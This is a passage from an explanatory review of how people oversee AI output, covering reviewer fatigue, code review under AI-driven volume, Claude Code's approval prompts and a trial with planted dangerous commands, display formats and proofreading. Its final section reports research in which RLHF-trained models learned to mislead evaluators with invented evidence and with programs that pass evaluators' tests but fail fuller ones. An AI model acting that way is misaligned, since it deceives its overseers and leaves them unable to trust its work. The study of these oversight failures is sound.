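A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women did find a significant loss. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists detected 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms. The English study estimated a fall of about 4% over the same number of cases, so the two studies may well have found the same small effect, although it was significant only in the Norwegian one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that the Norwegian radiologists might have left difficult cases for later, or that higher-risk women might have been placed early in the batch.

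For every 1,000 women, the Norwegian radiologists missed 0.2 more cancers and spared ten healthy women further tests, which is 50 false alarms avoided for each extra cancer missed. Whether long sessions are a good idea depends on whether a missed cancer is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour uninterrupted sessions of whatever length the reader chooses, because readers go back to recalling more women for tests after a break, and recall even more at the start of a day.

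People who review AI drafts in long runs might also become faster and less suspicious, but this may be riskier for them than it was for the English readers. Those readers started by recalling nearly 5% of women when fewer than 1% had cancer, so they had many false alarms to cut. The physicians in Biro's simulation already sent more than a third of the flawed drafts without any edits. If they became less suspicious, they would probably let more harmful errors through.

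### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Code reviewers choose how long to spend on each item but not how many items arrive. Developers submit finished work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its pull requests per engineer using AI. The company reached the target ten months later.

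The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median length of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
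| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | About 19% | About 84% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from about 56% to about 70%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and He and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers missed. They found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, and developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but both measures count only problems that somebody noticed and dealt with. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people would previously have caught. The study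 is much better evidence of how a faster pace affects reviewers' behaviour than of how it affects the number of errors that get through review.

Careful review did not get faster. Among merged pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the volume rose. The company kept up with the higher volume by merging more changes without human review.

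Skipping some items can be better than skimming all of them, depending on how quickly a reviewer starts to find errors. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 12 pull requests, each equally likely to contain an error, and the chance of catching an error after t minutes is

chance = 1 − e^(−t/5)

Whether it is better to skim every pull request or review half of them properly depends on how long the reviewer needs to understand each change. If the reviewer can find errors from the start, spending five minutes on each pull request catches 63% of the errors, while spending ten minutes on half of them and ignoring the rest catches 43%. If the reviewer needs the first three minutes to understand what a change is for and can find errors only after that, skimming catches 33% and properly reviewing half catches 38%.

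Short replies to patients probably resemble the first case, and large code changes the second. Skipping is easier to justify if the reviewer can tell which half is riskier, and harder to justify if programmers learn which changes nobody will read.

### Approval prompts

An AI coding agent may ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Each prompt interrupts the user's work, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds a day. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about its own coding agent, describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

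On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would stop asking for each approval by default on most individual and team plans. In the new default, auto mode, an automated check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. In October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its other Claude apps.

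Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone does not show carelessness, because an ideal reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and they are less likely to have a preference about a routine command.

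Users' settings are better evidence. Almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. People may stop reviewing altogether if a format annoys them enough.

### The trial with planted commands

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran its automated check on the same commands. The breakdown below comes from its published totals.

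| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Having the testers review every command as well would have raised the total caught from 937 to only 943. The testers also did worse on the dangerous commands that the check missed, rejecting only 5% of them, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

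Each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not state how many prompts a typical session contained, but for a tester who had already answered 50, the dangerous command made up less than 2% of the prompts so far.

This decline looks like a vigilance decrement, a drop in attention over time, but the rarity of dangerous commands could also explain it. Testers who had answered 50 prompts had worked longer and had also seen 50 harmless commands in a row. Each tester faced the dangerous command only once, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could randomly assign when the dangerous command appears and show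 some testers a few dangerous commands early on.

The published results also leave out how often testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3%, the share of all prompts that ordinary users reject, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. If they rejected only 0.5%, d′ would be about 1.5 and the criterion about 1.8. Either way, testers were very reluctant to reject anything, but it is unclear how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones when they looked. The automated check's false alarm rate is also missing. That rate matters because a check that blocked half of all harmless commands would be useless even if it caught 89% of dangerous ones. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which suggests the check is far less strict than that.

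Anthropic has an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, published the trial to justify removing the prompts, and advertises that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. People protecting their own files might do better, but they would have to do several times better to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

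Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model judged the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

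The trial is good evidence against asking a person to approve every command. It is weaker evidence against human approval in general, because it did not test occasional prompts reserved for risky actions. A user who gets two prompts a day, both for risky actions, has less reason to expect every prompt to be harmless and less reason to switch the prompts off.

### Delays and first judgements

One remedy for hasty approval is to make people slow down. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Participants followed wrong advice less often under these conditions than when the advice appeared immediately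 with an explanation, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. However, participants liked the more effective designs less.

A later test with professionals suggests that forcing people to judge first may make them more sceptical without making them more discerning. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with AI assistance. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. In signal detection terms, this looks like a lower criterion for rejecting the AI's advice, with no sign of a higher d′. Such a shift would help reviewers who accept too much advice, but harm those who already reject good advice.

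First judgements are also hard to make for much AI output. A radiologist can assess an X-ray before seeing what the AI system found, but someone reviewing a drafted report would have to write much of it themselves first. It would take less work to list what the report must contain, such as the patient's allergies and current medicines, before opening the draft. The list might help the reviewer notice omissions, though neither experiment tested it.

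Delays are simpler to add, but people may wait them out without checking anything, as Fleck and Mitroff suspected of the "speeding tickets". A five-second delay on every approval prompt would also add more than eight minutes a day for someone who sees 100 prompts, almost all of it spent on harmless commands. That would give users another reason to switch the prompts off. Delaying only the few riskiest actions would add almost no time, and the prompt could show what the command would change while the user waits.

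## Modality: flat images, volumes, text, diagrams and speech

Modality is the kind of display used, such as a flat image, a stack of images, written text, a diagram or speech. Layout is how material is arranged within one kind of display. Reading a list of a patient's medicines aloud instead of showing it in writing changes the modality, while moving the most dangerous medicine to the top of the written list changes only the layout. Experiments often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell whether modality or layout made the difference.

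A change of modality can also change how much information people get. A CT scan contains depth that a single X-ray lacks, so a difference in how well people read the two could come from the extra information or from the display. A comparison is more informative when people get strictly more information in one modality and still do worse with it, because the display must then be the problem.

### Small targets in image stacks

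Miguel Eckstein's laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has repeatedly found this with small targets in three-dimensional images. Radiologists usually view these images by scrolling through a stack of flat slices one at a time. *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images* (Lago, Abbey and Eckstein, 2020) compared searching a stack of 100 slices with searching a single slice.

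Seven students looked for one of two targets in computer-generated noise, shown as either a single flat slice or a stack of 100 slices. The small target was a sharp-edged sphere that imitated a microcalcification, a speck of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. The large target was a soft blob that imitated a mass. The students knew which target to look for, had unlimited time and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Half of the trials contained a target. When there was a target, the single slice always came from its middle, so the stack contained everything in the flat image and 99 more slices.

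The students detected the large target more accurately in the stack than in the single slice, but they were significantly worse at detecting the small target in the stack. Rarity and time limits cannot explain this. Neither can a lack of information in the stack, because a mathematical model that made ideal use of the images did better with the stack for both targets.

In another experiment, a marker showed six other students where the target might be, and the stack opened at the right slice. Accuracy was then 32 percentage points higher for the small target than for the large one. When the students had to search the whole stack, the difference between the two targets was not significant. So how obvious an error looks once someone points to it is a poor guide to how often people will find it unaided.

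The explanation is that vision is sharp only near the point where a person is looking. The small sphere was easy to detect near that point but hard further out, where the blob stayed fairly visible. Most misses of the small target in the stack were search errors, in which the students never looked at it. According to *Medical Image Quality Metrics for Foveated Model Observers* (2021), people searching a 100-slice stack looked directly at the small target in only 15% of trials.

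A rough calculation shows why. Researchers often assume that people can examine a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees around the point they are looking at. On that assumption, covering one slice in the 2020 experiment takes about 20 looks, or seven seconds at three looks a second. Covering all 100 slices takes about 2,000 looks, or 11 minutes. The small target extended through about six slices, so a perfectly systematic searcher could examine every fifth slice and finish in a little over two minutes. That is still 20 times as long as it takes to search the flat image.

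Breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, produces 50 to 90 slices per scan, and radiologists typically spend two to three minutes reading them. Klein (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Search Errors in 3D Volumetric Images*, estimates that this leaves time for at most about 14 looks per slice.

Experience does not seem to stop people from missing small targets in image stacks. *Interactions of lesion detectability and size across single-slice DBT and 3D DBT* (Lago, Abbey and colleagues, 2018) tested eight radiologists on simulated breasts. The radiologists were worse at detecting specks in the full stack than in its central slice alone, but showed no significant difference for masses. *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets* (Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2021) found that 12 radiologists had high miss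 rates for small targets in stacks.

*Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* reports a seemingly opposite result. People located small targets more efficiently in three-dimensional images and large ones more efficiently in flat images, relative to the best possible performance on each task. But the paper notes that the images in the other experiments could fill a much larger part of the visual field, up to 30 degrees, or about 40 centimetres at a viewing distance of 75 centimetres. If a smaller picture keeps more of each slice close to the point of gaze, the conflict supports the eye-movement explanation. It also suggests that how much a stack impairs performance depends on how large each slice appears.

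### Stopping too soon

People overestimate how much of an image stack they have searched. UC Santa Barbara's *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage* reports that participants in the 2021 study examined only about half of the search area but estimated they had covered more than 80%.

Klein investigated why observers missed targets in stacks even with unlimited time. Klein first measured how far from their point of gaze six trained observers could detect each target, and asked them to estimate that distance themselves. The observers then searched flat images and stacks. Going by their own estimates, when they gave up on a stack they had covered its width and height about as thoroughly as they would a flat image. They seemed to stop when they felt they had covered the picture once, with too little allowance for depth. That would explain the misses, but six people are too few to settle the matter.

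Telling people to search for longer removed 75% of the small-target misses in the 2021 study, with no increase in false alarms. Planted targets and bursts of frequent targets mostly made people more willing to flag things, which tended to raise false alarms as well. Longer searching can increase d′ because it gives people evidence they would otherwise miss. It takes more time but is a good remedy for search errors. It should help less when a reader has already looked at a speck and dismissed it.

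Klein, Lago and colleagues, in *A 2D synthesized image improves the 3D search for foveated visual systems*, gave people a flat overview computed from the whole stack. It directed their eyes to suspicious areas and reduced search errors. Klein, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals*, found that machine-added marks helped more with small targets in stacks than in flat images.

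Extra readers can help too, depending on how they combine their judgements. In Klein's experiments, a group outperformed its best member if at least one person had looked at the target and that person's judgement could override the majority. A majority vote can miss a target that one reader spotted if most of the group never looked at it.

*What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that volumes generally produce a higher hit rate and a lower false alarm rate than flat images, partly because organs no longer overlap in the picture. But volumes take much longer to read, and readers look at a smaller share of each one. A clinic that switches from flat images to volumes could therefore find more cancers overall while missing more small specks.

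### Drillers and scanners

Radiologists search stacks of image slices in two main ways. Drew and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 radiologists looking for nodules in lung scans, in the same experiment in which most of them overlooked the gorilla. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one region of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack, then did the same for another region. "Scanners" looked all over one slice before moving to the next, and often went through the stack only once.

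According to *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, a review of eye-tracking research, the drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules. But they also had more practice, reading an average of about 45 chest scans a week compared with 20 for the scanners, according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*. Drilling may have helped them find nodules, or experienced radiologists may find more nodules and also happen to drill. Wolfe, who worked on the experiment, wrote in 2016 that the data could not show which method was better, and suggested testing this by telling novices to drill or scan in artificial images.

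Zhang and Eckstein (2026) compared the two methods in *When to Drill and When to Scan*. Twelve people used both methods while the display scrolled automatically, and had to say where the target was after 21 looks and again after 80. Drilling worked better for a large target when time was short, and scanning worked better for a small target when time was plentiful. A computer model of an ideal searcher with human-like vision also mostly drilled for the large target, but alternated between the two methods for the small one.

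Drillers rely on peripheral vision, which is efficient if the target is visible there. A small speck needs a direct look, so the searcher has to move their eyes around each slice. Lung nodules may also suit drilling because they appear and disappear abruptly as the reader scrolls. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* suggests that this flicker may attract attention as a sudden movement does. Blood vessels change more gradually because they continue through many slices.

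Peripheral vision can partly make up for low coverage if it guides the eyes well. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* cites a study by Rubin and colleagues in which radiologists covered only 26% of the lung tissue but looked directly at about 75% of the nodules. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of how carefully someone has searched. But a person who relies on peripheral vision will do much better with errors that stand out there than with errors that need a close look.

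A hospital that taught all its radiologists to drill might find more large abnormalities but miss more small ones. Teaching both methods, and explaining which targets each one suits, would probably work better. This recommendation goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since Zhang and Eckstein tested only a dozen people, who could not control the scrolling.

### Three-dimensional baggage images

Flat X-rays of baggage can show a threat in a misleading colour, and looking longer doesn't correct this. The standard colours show roughly what an object is made of. Organic materials, including food, fabric and most explosives, appear orange, while metal appears blue. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that where an organic object overlaps a metal one, the scanner averages the two materials and may colour the area green, which usually indicates something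 less threatening. A screener may therefore look straight at an explosive and see a colour that suggests it is harmless.

In experiments described in the same review, people detected substantially fewer targets as objects overlapped more. They were less likely to look at the target, and less likely to identify it when they did. When the objects were transparent, as in X-rays, people also took longer because they had to work out which outlines belonged together.

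Newer scanners address overlap by showing the bag from two perpendicular directions, or by using CT to produce an image the screener can rotate or view in slices. In laboratory simulations, people who can rotate the image detect targets more accurately than people who see two fixed views, but they take longer. Airports would have to allow for that extra time, since screeners usually have only a few seconds per bag.

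Slices might also cause new misses, because a screener who spots something suspicious in an early slice may follow it through the stack and overlook a weapon that appears later. In 2019 the review identified only one study of a comparable task, so this concern was then plausible but not established. Findings from radiology may not transfer well to baggage screening, because a radiologist knows roughly what a healthy lung looks like at each depth, while a suitcase can contain almost anything.

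### Paper and screens

In the 1980s, John Gould and colleagues at IBM found that people proofread 20 to 30% more slowly on computer screens than on paper. In *Reading from CRT Displays Can Be as Fast as Reading from Paper* (1987), they reported that the difference disappeared when a high-resolution screen showed smooth, dark letters on a light background. This suggests that poor image quality slowed readers, rather than screens themselves.

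Later results with ordinary flat-panel displays are consistent with this. Köpper, Mayr and Buchner (2016), in *Reading from computer screen versus reading from paper*, found that people proofread equally fast and equally well on screen and on paper. Participants reported more eyestrain on the screen and strongly preferred paper, but the eyestrain difference disappeared when the researchers placed the screen and paper at the same angle.

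Delgado, Vargas and colleagues (2018), in *Don't throw away your printed books*, combined 54 studies and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on screens, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The difference was larger when readers had limited time. It had also grown since 2000 even as screens improved, so image quality cannot be the whole explanation. People may read less carefully on screens because they are used to skimming there.

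People checking AI output should find misspellings as well on a modern screen as on paper. Paper might help slightly with a long argument in which the error lies in how one claim follows from another, though this is an inference from comprehension tests. But a reviewer with a printed brief cannot click through to the source of a figure, and a small gain in comprehension would usually not justify losing that ability.

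### Reasoning shown as text, code or a graph

Language models usually present their reasoning as paragraphs of text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch more errors when the same steps appear in another form. They recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four whose average times were unusually short or long. Each of the remaining 125 saw one of four formats.

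Every student checked ten solutions to school-level maths problems, most of them four to seven steps long, with no time limit. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different type of error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit conversion, a missing step or an invented fact. Students judged whether each solution was right and, if not, identified the faulty step. An AI model produced all four versions from the same labelled steps, so the reasoning and errors stayed the same.

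| Format | How the steps appeared | Correct judgements | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Paragraphs | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepped text | One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | Quantities linked by the operations between them | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

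All three new formats significantly improved students' accuracy and their ability to locate the faulty step compared with plain text. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. Students using them were also slightly faster on average, though no two formats differed significantly in time. The gain in accuracy therefore did not come from spending longer on each solution.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked everything wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms. A format could have improved accuracy by the same amount merely by making students more suspicious.

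The results for locating the faulty step are more convincing, because a student who only suspects an error would still have to guess among four to seven steps, and would be right just 14 to 25% of the time. Accuracy rose from 66.1% with plain text to 85.2% with the graph, which is good evidence that the graph helped students understand more of the reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues chose the one-to-nine ratio because they worried that students would tire of the 18 solutions a balanced set would have required. That is reasonable, but it meant that most solutions contained errors, whereas errors are uncommon in most AI review. Students who expect nearly every solution to be correct would probably miss more errors in every format. The graph's advantage might then shrink because people approve a tidy diagram after a glance, or grow because they are unwilling to read paragraphs closely when they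 expect no errors.

The new formats also placed the problem next to the reasoning, summarised its main quantities and gave each variable its own colour. Stepped text had all of these features and produced an improvement of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the graph. These features may therefore account for more than half of the graph's gain. The five-point difference between the two formats is not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that a diagram is better than well-presented text. A graph without these features would have been a useful fifth format to test.

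Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats for any single type of error, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the benefits are general. But each student saw only one example of each type, which gives about 31 judgements per type in each format. With so few, a difference of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The graph could help a lot with missing steps and not at all with miscalculations, and the experiment would probably not have detected the difference.

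The paper also reports exactly the same test result for differences in accuracy, in locating the faulty step and in time, which is almost certainly a copying error. The separate comparisons with plain text have their own values, and they support the differences in accuracy and in locating the faulty step. The claim of an overall difference in time is best ignored.

School maths problems suit this kind of checking because everything a student needs is on the screen. The financial briefs in *Counting the Bandages*, by contrast, included some figures from the wrong period or company. A graph would label such a figure neatly and show correct arithmetic leading from it to a wrong conclusion. Diagrams seem more likely to expose a bad connection between steps than a bad input, though Zhou and colleagues did not compare the two directly. No display can show reasoning that a model did not write down,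 and frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

### Speech and screenshots

Written text stays in place while a person checks it, but speech disappears once it is heard. In *Cognitive Load Theory, Modality of Presentation and the Transient Information Effect*, Leahy and Sweller (2011) found that children learning to read graphs learned more from written explanations than from spoken ones when the explanations were long, but more from spoken ones when they were short. Leahy and Sweller argue that listeners have to hold earlier parts of a long explanation in memory while they take in the rest.

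The experiment measured learning, not error detection, but the same difficulty should affect anyone who checks a spoken AI answer. A listener can easily judge a single sentence such as "your appointment is on Tuesday". It is harder to notice that a total at the end of a two-minute summary contradicts a figure at the start, because the listener must remember the first number or replay the recording, while a reader can look back and compare the two. Omissions would probably be hard to catch as well, because the listener has no page to compare with a checklist.

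Speech might help overseers catch errors they would miss by skipping a paragraph, because a listener hears every sentence unless they stop the recording. They may still not pay attention to all of it. For a long or important answer, it is probably safest to provide the text even if the user also wants to hear it.

An AI agent that books travel or fills in forms can show its user a written log, a series of screenshots or both. The log is the agent's own description of what it did and may be wrong, like the false trace in the restaurant experiment. A screenshot can reveal the error if the user notices the relevant detail.

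A long series of screenshots resembles a stack of image slices, since the user moves through many similar pictures in which a small area may matter. If the results from Eckstein's laboratory apply to screenshots, users would readily notice that an agent had opened the wrong website, but often miss a ticked box that turned a single payment into a monthly one. They would also overestimate how much they had checked. A one-page list of every field the agent changed might help, as the flat overview helped people searching image stacks, as long as software produced the list from the actual changes and not from the agent's own account.

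## Fluent wording and the errors proofreaders miss

Changing only the wording of a text can hide an error in it. Fluent text is grammatical, correctly spelled and easy to follow. Language models write fluently whether or not what they write is true, so reviewers can rarely rely on clumsy prose as a sign of an error. Proofreading research gives some idea of which errors readers miss in fluent text.

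### How readers repair a sentence

Eye-tracking research shows that skilled readers look directly at most words. They are more likely to skip a predictable word, but only if it really is the next word, which they can partly see before their eyes reach it. Huang and Staub (2021) explain in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* that this research has largely contradicted Kenneth Goodman, who in 1967 called reading a guessing game in which skilled readers take in a few cues and guess the rest. His theory would have helped explain why people miss misprints.

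Huang and Staub favour the explanation that readers treat a sentence as a message that may contain slips, and settle on what the writer most probably meant. By Bayes' rule,

P(meant | seen) ∝ P(meant) × P(seen | meant)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely a writer is to intend a given meaning. The second is how likely a writer who intends it is to produce the words on the page. Suppose an ordinary meaning is 1,000 times as likely as the odd literal one, and one in 100 writers who intend it make this slip. The odds are then 10 to 1 that the sentence is a slip. If only one writer in 10,000 would make the slip, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the literal meaning.

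Experiments by Gibson and colleagues fit this account. People who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" tend to supply the missing "to". They are much less willing to ignore the extra "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", presumably because writers drop small words more often than they add them. People also made fewer of these corrections when many of the other sentences were implausible.

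That last result resembles the prevalence effect, but in reading rather than visual search. A reader who rarely sees an error may take an odd sentence for a slip and read on. But the experiments tested how people understood the sentences, not whether they noticed anything wrong. A question such as "Did the daughter receive something?" may also have encouraged a charitable answer.

Mind-wandering explains the misses less well, because people overlook some errors even in single sentences they know they should check. Another theory is that readers process several words at once and lose track of their order. This might explain why they miss swapped words, but not why they overlook missing words.

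### Detection rates by type of error

Staub and colleagues (2019) tracked people's eyes as they read 108 sentences one at a time. After 36 of the sentences, readers were asked whether anything had been wrong. The other 72 were followed by ordinary comprehension questions, so that people would read for meaning and not just look for mistakes. Huang and Staub used a very similar method to test swapped words. Later, 17 children aged seven and eight read the 2019 sentences.

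| Error | Example | Adults' detection rate | Children's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | jumped off the swing swing | about 90% | 70% |
| Swapped words | The boy on sat the school bus | about 86% | not tested |
| Missing "the" | jumped off swing | 67% | 31% |
| Repeated "the" | jumped off the the swing | 46% | 18% |

Adults almost never flagged a correct sentence. The children flagged 17% of correct sentences and 18% of those with a repeated "the", so they could not detect the repetition, even though they read slowly and often looked at both copies of the word.

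Looking at the error helped adults catch it, but they still missed 34% of the repetitions of "the" when their eyes landed on both copies. When they missed one, their eyes lingered no longer than on a normal sentence. These misses are recognition errors in Kundel and colleagues' scheme. Slower readers caught somewhat more repeated and swapped words, but individual readers did not speed up on the sentences where they missed an error.

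The errors that people missed most often were also the most harmless, since a repeated "the" doesn't change a sentence's meaning. A missing "not" is just as short but reverses the meaning, and readers may miss it at a different rate.

Misspellings that are not words, such as "teh", are easier to catch than wrong words that exist, such as "form" for "from". Wrong words that sound right are especially hard to catch. *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Mouthaan and Vitello, 2022) describes experiments in which people missed more errors like "bored" for "board" than errors like "beard" for "board". The problem was worse when the context made the correct word predictable, particularly if that word was common. People also noticed misspellings less often when the wrong letter was as tall as the right one and so kept the word's outline.

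People can miss errors of meaning even when they know the correct fact. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson reported that many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and it depends on the wrong word being close to the right one. Moses, like Noah, is a major Old Testament figure, but hardly anyone would accept Napoleon in Noah's place.

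### Familiar text

Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, had people write texts and then proofread them, and reported that errors are harder to detect in one's own writing. The first of two later eye-tracking experiments found no such effect. The second had people study their own text until they knew it very well, and found only a weak, non-significant effect.

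Familiarity with someone else's text may not help much either. In earlier experiments, summarised by Mouthaan and Vitello, Daneman and Stainton had some people read an error-free version of a 1,100-word text before proofreading it. These readers still had particular trouble with wrong words that sounded right, and Daneman and Stainton thought they had read less carefully the second time.

A person reviewing an AI draft may have a slight advantage because they did not write it, but that advantage could disappear over several rounds of revision. Someone who has asked an AI system for five versions of a report has read most of its sentences five times, and an error introduced in the fifth version is surrounded by sentences they remember checking. A colleague who has not seen the earlier versions might be a better final reader, though none of these experiments tested that.

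### What this predicts for AI output

Language models rarely misspell words or write "the" twice in a row. Most of their errors are in meaning, fact or logic, and appear in fluent sentences. A reviewer can miss the previous quarter's revenue in a sentence about this quarter, just as readers miss that the question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah. AI output therefore contains fewer of the errors that proofreaders catch best than a person's rough draft does, and leaves the reviewer with the harder ones.

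This prediction goes beyond the proofreading evidence. The experiments on repeated and missing words did not include factual errors, so we can't use them to compare how often reviewers catch each kind. When the evidence against a factual error is in another document, the error is hard to catch however the text is worded. Fluent text could even help, because a reviewer with no spelling to correct has more attention left for the facts.

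*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) supports the idea that surface flaws make people suspicious of everything else in an answer. Crowdworkers rated some answers that belonged to a different request. They rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factually accurate, although they had instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. If one visible fault makes people suspect others, they may not be suspicious enough of an answer without visible faults.

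### Assertive answers

In their main experiment on wording, Hosking and colleagues gave several language models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively, cautiously, in complex language, or in simple language. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers carefully marked a subset themselves, 300 examples for each type of error, to estimate the true error rates.

The crowdworkers underestimated how many answers contained factual errors or misrepresented the request, more so when the answers were assertive and less so when they were cautious. Complex language had no significant effect on their estimates of factual errors.

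The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more. The hesitant tone therefore probably led people to flag sound answers as well as catch more of the flawed ones. Tone seems to shift the criterion (how readily people flag an answer), and these results show no sign that caution raises d′ (how well people distinguish flawed answers from sound ones). If a company told its AI system to sound less certain, people might catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

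However, the cautious answers differed in more than tone, as they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The models also refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% normally, although Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison. The "expert" judgements came from the same researchers who had proposed the hypothesis. A stricter test would take one false statement and change only how confidently it is worded, for example from "revenue was" to "revenue appears to have been".

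### Models trained on approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that get high predicted ratings. If people approve false answers that sound right, the training rewards those too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer an AI system gave to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and no evaluator knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

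| Task | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after | Evaluators' overall error rate before | Overall error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' correctness on either task. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two possible answers ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

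In the programming task, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, and their error rate rose by almost exactly the same amount. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all of the extra approvals went to wrong ones. Greater leniency alone should have raised approvals of correct programs too, unless evaluators were already approving nearly all of them, so the result looks like a fall in d′. The evaluators put in no less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

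The model's errors also changed after training. Before, when it argued for a wrong answer, it might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence that evaluators found convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. An earlier version had passed 58.3% of that set but failed the evaluator's first test.

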